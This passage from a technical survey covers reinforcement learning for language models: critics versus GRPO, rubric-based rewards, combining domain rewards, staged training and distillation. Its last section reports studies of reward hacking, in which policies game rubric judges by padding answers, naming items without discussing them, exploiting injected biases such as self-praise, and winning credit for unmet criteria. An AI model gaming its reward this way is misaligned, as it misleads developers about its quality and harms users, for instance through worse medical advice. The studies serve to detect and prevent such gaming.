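| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO's lead disappeared by 1,024 rollouts, and the version that relied most on the critic fell behind, as the formula predicts for a biased gradient. On the agent task, GRPO caught up at 2,048 rollouts. Each agent result comes from a single training seed, so the order of the two PPO versions means little, but their lead over GRPO is more convincing because both versions held it at both smaller batch sizes. SAO's batch of 128 falls in this range, which may explain part of its advantage over GRPO, and the advantage may not last at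 much larger batches.

The direct evidence for the formula comes from the control tasks, where about two million rollouts per checkpoint gave a nearly exact policy gradient. Wei and colleagues estimated $c$ and $v$ from the largest batches and used them to predict the cosine at smaller ones, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale grew from 144 with five actions to 4,032 with 200. PPO always had lower alignment there, but it had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't reliably reduce noise. For language models, stale data and AdamW weaken the link between gradient direction and progress. The formula is a plausible explanation for the language-model scores, which fit it but don't test it directly.

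### The cost in GPU-hours

For the terminal agent, PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512 and needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. For a team training only one model, adding the pretraining would bring the total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

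This saving applies to runs with the same number of updates. Every agent run made 200 updates, so GRPO generated four times as many rollouts to reach the same score. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether GRPO could have reached that score with fewer rollouts by making more updates with batches of 128.

At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO scored level with the two PPO versions and used 18–29% less compute. In ScaleRL, training with larger batches improved performance more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, so teams with the largest budgets may have the least use for a critic. Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the agent runs, so a critic is more useful when rollouts take more compute. The compute estimates also leave out the sandboxes' processor time, which grows with the number of rollouts.

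A more accurate critic doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues' privileged critic, which saw the reference solution, explained 97% of the variance in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. But the policies' validation accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, so the reference solution mostly helped when little of the answer was left to generate. In Sudoku, a critic that sees the completed grid can detect a wrong move immediately, which may be why Venkatraman and colleagues saw their largest gain there.

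The batch sizes at which GRPO catches up could also change with a different model or a better critic. Wei and colleagues used only one starting model for each language task and didn't vary the critic's size. Their PPO also rescaled the advantages in every batch, the step that Qi and colleagues recommend removing. No one has run BPCO over the same range of batch sizes.

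## Rubrics as rewards, and several domain rewards in one pipeline (2025–2026)

Most of the experiments on critics used rewards that a program can compute, but no program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is complete and safe, and a general reward model may have learned little about medicine. A *rubric reward* replaces the reward model's single overall judgement with a written list of criteria for the prompt. A judge, usually another language model, rates how well the answer meets each criterion, and the ratings are combined into one number.

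### Who writes the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubrics. It receives the question and a reference answer and returns a title, a description and a weight for each criterion. Every criterion belongs to one of four categories: essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning, optional extras such as brevity, and pitfalls. The reference answer is only a guide, since it may leave out things that a good answer could contain.

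Experts can also write the criteria. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel out several useful ones. For RubricHub, a 2026 dataset, several language models propose criteria, which the developers merge and then make more demanding. This method can cover far more prompts, but it doesn't require anyone with medical training to approve the criteria.

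The usual way to get one number is a weighted sum. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a patient asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria with invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: tells the patient to call emergency services | 5 | met | missed |
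| Important: explains the possible causes | 3 | missed | met |
| Optional: is brief | 1 | missed | met |
| Pitfall: doesn't suggest waiting until tomorrow | 2 | met | met |
| **Reward** | | **0.64** | **0.55** |

*Rubrics as Rewards* defines an answer that misses an essential point as invalid. But B's weighted score is only 0.09 below A's, because its good style and reasoning make up for the missing advice.

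The alternative is to show the judge the whole list and ask for one overall score, say from 1 to 10. The judge can then fail the response for the missing advice alone, but the developers can't see which criterion lowered the score. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) prefer to sum separate verdicts because that makes a low reward easy to trace. They summarise *Rubrics as Rewards* and several similar papers as showing that weighted rubrics work better than a single score from a judge.

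Rubrics can also supplement checkers. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either type alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning steps in mathematics that checking only the final answer would have missed.

### A rubric from 100 expert gradings

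Bansal and colleagues work at Vanguard, an investment company. They trained a model to rewrite a user's question as a better search query, a task in which only a specialist can say whether a rewrite is good. Specialists graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The explanations covered four properties, which became the criteria: the rewrite should keep the user's intent, keep names and numbers, be specific and be well formed. During training, a frozen judge gives each criterion a score $s_c$ of 0, 1 or 2, and the expert part of the reward is

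$$R_{\text{expert}}=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}$$

with weights that sum to 1. Before training, the team compared the judge's scores with the experts' grades to make sure that it ranked strong rewrites above weak ones.

The full reward is a weighted average of $R_{\text{expert}}$ and an automatic retrieval score, which rises when passages containing the answer appear near the top of the results. Two multipliers can lower the retrieval score. One falls as low as 0.4 if the rewrite drops the question's words and names, and the other falls as low as 0.5 if the query is malformed. A rewrite that fails both tests completely keeps a fifth of its retrieval score.

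The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy, using GRPO with groups of eight. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under the combined reward. The share of relevant results found in the top three rose by up to 6% over the pass-or-fail baselines.

The gain is modest, and it isn't evidence about financial documents because the training questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of Google searches. The retrieval score requires a known answer to every question, which a company won't have for most customer queries. More than half of Bansal and colleagues' groups gave the policy nothing to learn from, although they argue that graded rewards almost always differ within a group.

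### All or nothing

A stricter rule prevents good style from making up for an unmet requirement. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe for training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. In the instruction-following stage, the rubric lists only requirements, and an answer earns a positive reward only if it meets all of them. Python functions check criteria such as the number of paragraphs, and a judge checks the rest, such as whether a restaurant suggestion respects an allergy the user mentioned earlier.

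After 90 GRPO steps, accuracy had risen from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar formatting instructions, and from 31.1% to 55.8% on Multi-challenge, a multi-turn benchmark. When the team tried rubrics of about ten criteria, some of them optional, the policy learned to write long, repetitive answers.

All-or-nothing rewards can be too rare to learn from. If an answer has an independent 60% chance of meeting each of six criteria, it has less than a 5% chance of meeting all six, and nearly half of all groups of 16 answers contain no success. Chang and colleagues reduced the number of such groups by removing prompts that a stronger model failed all four times. They also removed prompts that the policy already passed more than 80% of the time.

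### From an answer to an advantage

A *reward service* is the program that scores rollouts for the trainer. When a rollout ends, the service receives the prompt, the answer and anything else needed for scoring, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a rubric. It then extracts the part of the answer to be scored and checks it. In Rufus-Air's coding stage, the service takes the last block of Python code, runs it in a sandbox and returns 1 if all the tests pass. It uses at most 50 tests to save time, and it uses the same ones for every answer to a problem because different tests could give equally good programs different rewards.

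The result enters training as one number per rollout, at the last token in PPO and in the comparison within the group in GRPO.

Sometimes the service fails for a reason unrelated to the answer, such as a sandbox that doesn't start or a dropped connection. Returning 0 would penalize the policy for that failure. Suppose three of four answers earn 1, 1 and 0, and the fourth gets no score. If the missing score counts as 0, the fourth answer receives an advantage of −0.5 before any rescaling, even if it was correct. Rufus-Air labels such rollouts as aborted and removes them before calculating the group's mean, so the other three get +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. Timeouts need more care because they can come from an overloaded server or from an endless loop in the policy's own program, and removing the rollout in the second case would leave the mistake unpenalized.

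Rufus-Air excludes answers that reach the length limit from the loss in its mathematics and coding stages. In its web search stage, a rollout that uses up its budget without giving a final answer receives a reward of −0.1.

Judge calls can add a lot of computation. Each instruction-following step produced 4,096 answers. If Chang and colleagues sampled their two datasets in proportion to size, about 2,000 of those answers belonged to conversations with an average of 2.7 criteria each. Judging them would take roughly 5,300 verdicts per step and 480,000 over the stage, minus those that Python could settle. In the search stage, they used a 32-billion-parameter judge because it had to score 512 rollouts per step, and reserved a stronger, independent judge for evaluation.

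### A separate service for each field

Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a much larger system, with more than 30 scoring services for 16 kinds of task. For mathematics, a small classifier compares the final answer with the correct one and ignores differences in units or spacing. For programming, a sandbox runs unit tests in 36 languages. Most other tasks use a *generative reward model*, which compares two answers using a reference. Tencent trained it on about 200,000 human comparisons, showing each pair in both orders so that the model wouldn't learn to favour the answer shown first.

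Several services can score the answer to one prompt. A creative-writing answer, for instance, gets one score for quality and another for following the instructions. Rules for each field combine these scores, and the trainer then rescales the combined scores within the group.

Tencent trained the model with GRPO in two stages. The first used 300,000 prompts in programming, mathematics, logic and science. The second used 160,000 general prompts, kept 10% of the reasoning data in the mix and raised the KL penalty, to stop the model from forgetting what it had learned. The benchmark results compare the finished model with other companies' models, so they don't measure how much the separate services contributed.

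### Why scale matters in PPO and less in GRPO

Scores from different services rarely have the same scale. Suppose test results for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a reward model's scores for another have a standard deviation of 5. In PPO, the second prompt then affects the policy update about ten times as much as the first, and the same KL coefficient restrains it only a tenth as much. Whitening the advantages over the whole batch doesn't fix this, because it divides both prompts' advantages by the same number.

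GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation, so multiplying them all by ten has no effect. Developers can therefore mix prompts from several services without matching their scales. But the division also erases differences that mean something. If $m$ of $k$ answers earn the same higher reward and the others the same lower one, the advantage of a better answer is

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{(k-m)(k-1)}{mk}}$$

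according to Chang and colleagues, who use the sample standard deviation. The size of the gap doesn't appear in the formula. With 16 answers, a single fully correct one gets an advantage of 3.75. So does an answer with a reward of 0.1 for partial credit when the other 15 get 0.

This is a problem with judges, which don't always give the same answer the same grade. In their search stage, Chang and colleagues subtracted the mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. In runs that differed only in this choice, scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between such options, but their rewards came from a program that checks mathematical answers, with no partial credit or grading noise to amplify. Without the division, the scale of the rewards matters again, as it does in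 PPO.

### When one reward drowns another

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't balance several rewards for the *same* answer if the trainer adds them first. Suppose four answers get 1 or 0 for correctness and a helpfulness score up to 10. The last three columns give the advantages under three ways of combining the two, all with equal weights:

| Answer | Correct | Helpful | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Separate normalisation |
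|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.15 | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −0.23 | +1.51 | +0.61 |
| C | 0 | 9 | +1.61 | −0.90 | +0.57 |
| D | 0 | 5 | −0.23 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

With a weighted sum, helpfulness drowns correctness. Training reinforces only C, a wrong answer, and discourages both right ones.

A hard gate gives the helpfulness score to correct answers and 0 to the rest, so wrong answers can't earn reward for being pleasant. Gates suit requirements that nothing should outweigh, such as safety. Rufus-Air's search stage uses a gate that gives positive reward only to rollouts with a final answer and at least two successful tool calls. But if every answer in a group fails the gate, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group.

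A gate can also backfire with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores have no natural zero. In Rufus-Air, the reward model's scores for human-preferred answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.2. If a correct answer scores −4.2 and the gate sets a wrong answer's score to 0, training favours the wrong answer. The gate has to give failures a lower score than any passing answer can get.

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

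$$A_i=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{R_{j,i}-\mathrm{mean}(R_j)}{\mathrm{std}(R_j)}$$

where $R_{j,i}$ is reward $j$ for answer $i$. A final step, left out of the table, rescales the advantages over the whole batch. GDPO also keeps information that GRPO loses. Take two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the better answer wins on only one reward, GRPO gives the pair +1 and −1, and it gives them the same values if the better answer wins on both. GDPO gives +1 and −1 in the first case and +2 and −2 in the second, before the final step.

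In the table, GDPO still gives C a positive advantage. Normalising each reward separately lets the weights control the rewards' relative influence, but with equal weights, helpfulness can still compensate for a wrong answer. Raising the weight on correctness to 2 lowers C's advantage to −0.43 and raises A's to +0.82. GDPO can also amplify a reward that hardly varies. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the one that doesn't gets a large negative value for format alone.

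Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, compared GRPO and GDPO while training a 14-billion-parameter judge with four rewards, for a correct verdict, the quality of its reasoning, efficiency and format. Format reached its maximum after about 50 steps, while the others were still improving. They therefore tried weights that rise while a reward is below its target and fall once it has passed it. The table gives the judge's accuracy on two benchmarks that test whether it prefers the better answer:

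| Training | RewardBench, % | RM-Bench, % |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3 | 87.5 |

With GRPO and fixed weights, the judge did worse on RewardBench than it had before reinforcement learning, so a poor combination of rewards can be worse than no reinforcement learning. Adjusting the weights helped slightly more than switching to GDPO. The order of the middle rows is uncertain because the differences are small and the results don't include the spread across repeated runs.

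### A general reward model at the end

Rufus-Air trains one model in eight consecutive stages, ordered largely by how easily a policy could exploit each reward. Mathematics and coding come right after supervised fine-tuning because their checkers are the hardest to exploit. The last stage uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model trained on general preferences, to make answers more helpful, concise and harmless. This reward is the easiest to exploit, and putting it last limits how long the policy trains on it.

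The choice of prompts mattered a great deal. Training on all the prompts in HH-RLHF made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. Training on HelpSteer3, a dataset with more varied prompts, raised the reward slowly and also made the model worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Chang and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that couldn't reliably score such complex requests. They also ruled out prompts with many constraints and prompts for agents.

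Finally, they returned to HH-RLHF and removed every prompt whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, which left 75,815 of 112,052 prompts. They applied a length penalty to overlong answers only when their scores were positive. This makes sense if the penalty is multiplicative, because halving a score of −4 would raise it to −2 and reward the extra length.

The released model comes from iteration 29 of this stage. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The monitored mathematics and instruction-following scores changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing score remained below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the base model developers' own trained version, so a general reward model didn't suit every kind of open-ended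 task.

### Adapting a judge with a few hundred labels

A judge that is accurate on general questions may be much less accurate in a specialised field. Qian and colleagues propose a way to adapt a judge with only 200 to 500 labelled comparisons. A panel of larger models assess two answers independently, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. The compact judge learns to imitate the written discussion, so it can produce the whole exchange on its own.

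For a new field, the panel discusses each labelled comparison, and the developers train a LoRA adapter on the discussions that reach the right verdict. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and by 1.1 to 2.5 points on three other benchmarks. Even 200 examples helped, and using more than 500 added little.

The method needs few labels, but it still needs access to the panel, whose models have 260 billion parameters in total. The "new fields" were general benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics and coding, so results for law or clinical medicine could differ. Even the adapted judge gave inconsistent verdicts on about one in six JudgeBench pairs when the two answers swapped places. It is also slow for use in training, since it took 1.5 minutes to judge 100 pairs. At that speed, judging 4,096 pairs per update would take about an hour.

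### Training fields together or separately

A developer with several domain rewards can mix prompts from all the fields in each batch, train on one field after another, or train a specialist for each field and combine the specialists afterwards. Mixing is the simplest, but a batch with both short mathematics answers and searches with 100 tool calls can't finish until the searches do.

Rufus-Air's consecutive stages avoid that wait and allow different settings for each field. They also let one skill support the next: instruction following improved more when trained after reasoning than directly after supervised fine-tuning. But every stage changes the same weights and can undo earlier progress. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8% in the coding-agent stage but was back at 65.6% in the final model. Hunyuan-TurboS's 10% of old reasoning data protects against this with little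 extra training.

In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained specialist versions of a 0.65-billion-parameter model meant for robots and cars. They started each from the same fine-tuned model and used separate data and rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following, multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions. They then tried two ways of combining the specialists. One was TIES, which merges their weights without further training.

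The other was *on-policy distillation*. The combined model, or student, writes an answer, and the specialist for that field calculates how probable each token would have been under its own weights. The token's advantage is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

clipped to a fixed range. A token to which the specialist gives twice the student's probability gets +0.69. Every token therefore receives its own signal. Yang and colleagues also added rewards from answer checkers and tests. Some of the scores were:

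| Benchmark | Before | Specialist | TIES merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 61.0 | 83.9 | 68.9 | 78.6 |
| HumanEval, code | 37.8 | 70.1 | 13.4 | 46.3 |
| IFEval, instructions | 45.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 | 75.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 31.2 | 41.5 | 28.7 | 42.1 |
| ArenaHard, open questions | 1.2 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |

Distillation beat merging on all 13 benchmarks in the full comparison, and merging often left the model worse than before. But distillation kept only about a quarter of the specialist's gain on HumanEval, compared with over 90% on IFEval. Distillation also included further training with task rewards, which merging did not, so the comparison overstates what imitating the specialists achieved alone. A model this small may have less capacity for several skills than a large one.

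Training a separate specialist model for each domain has a practical advantage: each reward is used in its own run, so developers don't have to balance it against the others. But they have to train several models and then a final one. Yang and colleagues argue that training on all fields together causes interference between them, but neither their comparison nor the stage-by-stage results for Rufus-Air include a jointly trained model. The case against joint training therefore still rests mostly on argument rather than direct evidence, and a team with only two or three compatible rewards has little reason to rule it out.

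## How rubric rewards are over-optimised, and the rival explanations (2025–2026)

A written rubric is easier to inspect than a learned reward model, but policies over-optimise it too. The rubric score keeps rising after the answers start to get worse, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree on this pattern but disagree about its cause, and each proposed cause has a different remedy. For example, a team that switches to a better judge will gain little if the problem is how it combines the judge's verdicts.

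### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward does the most harm when it misranks very good answers. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO, so it rarely gives low-reward answers.

To measure the effect, they rank the starting model's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and treat the reward as a reordering of these ranks. Let $g(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at rank $u$. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model is then

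$$W=\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers still gives 90%, but reversing the better half lowers the win rate to 60%. The KL divergence is the same in all three cases.

The model assumes that two equally good answers always get the same reward. It therefore excludes the case where a judge overrates some bad answers because they are long or confident, which is the problem most of the other explanations describe.

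The remedy is to write criteria that separate excellent answers from merely good ones. The starting model rarely produces excellent answers, so stronger models have to supply them. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compares two strong answers and adds or sharpens criteria on which they differ. The new rubric scores all the candidate answers again, and the top two go into the next round. In one example, about a patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer mention urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

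Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on health and finance prompts. The win rates in the table are against Qwen3-8B, the developers' own post-trained version, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The benchmark scores come from HealthBench and PRBench-Finance, which use expert-written criteria.

| Rubric | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
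| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubric with four varied pairs made the decline start much later but did not prevent it.

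The accuracy of the rubrics partly supports the theory. Refinement with four varied pairs raised agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors, but only from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker answers. However, refinement with four pairs from a single model reached 49.2% on the strong answers and still trained a slightly worse policy than the varied pairs did, so accuracy on strong answers can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 was deliberately used both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so the benchmark scores are more independent evidence.

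### Criteria that never change

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, attribute over-optimisation to the use of a fixed rubric. Answers are scored against the same criteria at every training step, and many of these criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy that criterion wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

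Their two-judge protocol reveals the damage during training. Every 20 steps, two judges grade the policy's answers to a held-out benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gives the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, gives the gold score. The team also tracks the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the gold judge does not.

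A judge with a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, but it couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. A gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce this pattern, so the team also read the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run every answer reached the length limit.

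When Qwen3-8B was trained on medical prompts from RubricHub, its gold score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. Its proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. The science run did worse, with its gold score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, falling about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

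Rubric Dropout removes a new random subset of each prompt's criteria from the reward at every step. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is missing. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

All the rollouts for a prompt must share the same selection of criteria, or *mask*, because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose two identical answers meet only the first three of six equally weighted criteria. If one were scored on the first three and the other on the last three, they would score 1 and 0, and training would reinforce one copy and discourage the other.

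The random masks also add more noise to some advantages than to others. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average, and $w_k$ the criterion's weight. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's total lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

With $f=0.5$, a one-point lead has a standard deviation of 0.5 if it comes from a single criterion, but 0.16 if ten criteria contribute 0.1 each. Noise should therefore slow the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows general improvement, though Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

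The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent:

| Model | Medicine, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after a run's peak and hardly changed the peak score itself. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The benefit lasted through two passes over the data, so dropout did more than delay the same collapse. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the medical score was slightly lower than with the full rubric. Most of these differences come from single runs, and the medical gains of one or two points are small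 enough to be partly luck.

Dropping criteria independently works less well when some are near-duplicates. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, which removes the requirement half the time. It improved the gold score further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

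### Easy criteria that pay for a vital one

A weighted sum allows compensation, as the earlier chest-pain example showed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a main cause of over-optimisation and proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. For an emergency these might be ruling out danger, working out the cause and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

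$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight.

Ten equally weighted criteria might be split into groups of 4, 3 and 3, with the first group covering recognising an emergency. Answer A misses only one criterion, which is in the first group. Answer B handles the emergency correctly but misses two criteria in the second group.

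| Answer | Sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| A: misses one criterion in the first group | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: misses two criteria in the second group | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Grouping reverses the order and changes how much the policy gains from each improvement. Under the sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1 to the reward. Under grouping, meeting a criterion in the first group raises the expected reward by 0.4 times the probability that the other three hold. That gain is 0.05 if each of the three independently has a 50% chance of holding, and 0.29 if each has a 90% chance. Grouping therefore rewards the policy less for collecting scattered easy points and more for completing a nearly finished phase.

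Each group's description also ends with a *failure clause*, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's credit however good the rest is. A language model writes these descriptions once, before training, and a judge then gives one verdict per group.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures each medical policy in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for the individual conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote for recurring situations and which training never uses. One of them asks whether a referral to emergency care is clear or lies buried in text. The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training seeds, were:

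| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

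Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered almost a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing the criterion scores is itself harmful. But ProRubric recovered only 38%, and its score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the model's score before training. Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well, so strict all-or-nothing groups aren't essential. In all these versions, no criterion earns a fixed reward of its own.

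The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording removed the gain from naming an item. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the summed reward, but it lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points. A team could check its own rubrics this way for much less than the price of a training run.

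ProRubric still sums its group scores, so a policy can offset a low score in one phase with a high score in another. After training, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000, and the researchers attribute the remaining loss largely to the added material.

### Biased and inaccurate judges

The grading itself may also be at fault. Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a known bias to an ordinary judge's score. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

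$$R=J+0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is the ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a rigid format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on an instruction-following dataset, VerInstruct, and on HealthBench.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature happened to accompany good answers. On VerInstruct, over the first 60 steps, the odds of the favoured words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began to exploit them at step 116. The ratio was 0.86 for the format, exploited from step 301, and 0.53 for self-praise, exploited from step 478. This is plausibly because training on the real task already reinforces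 a feature that tends to accompany success. In the two runs without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

Training with the biased judge could leave the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the bias for self-praise. These experiments show that one bias is enough to spoil a run, but not how much real judges contribute to over-optimisation, because a bonus of 0.5 is very large when any score above 0.5 counts as a success.

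Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure the errors of judges that teams use in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the verdicts. In a test before training, judged by the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly accepted about 5% in both fields.

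Their *exploitation rate* covers only criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected 25 steps earlier. It is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In just over a third of these mistakes, the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only part of it. In most of the others, it gave credit for something the answer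 only implied, or accepted a related but different claim.

Checking every step with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. The policy $\pi$ writes answers with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and the software measures how much less likely the same answers are without the rubric:

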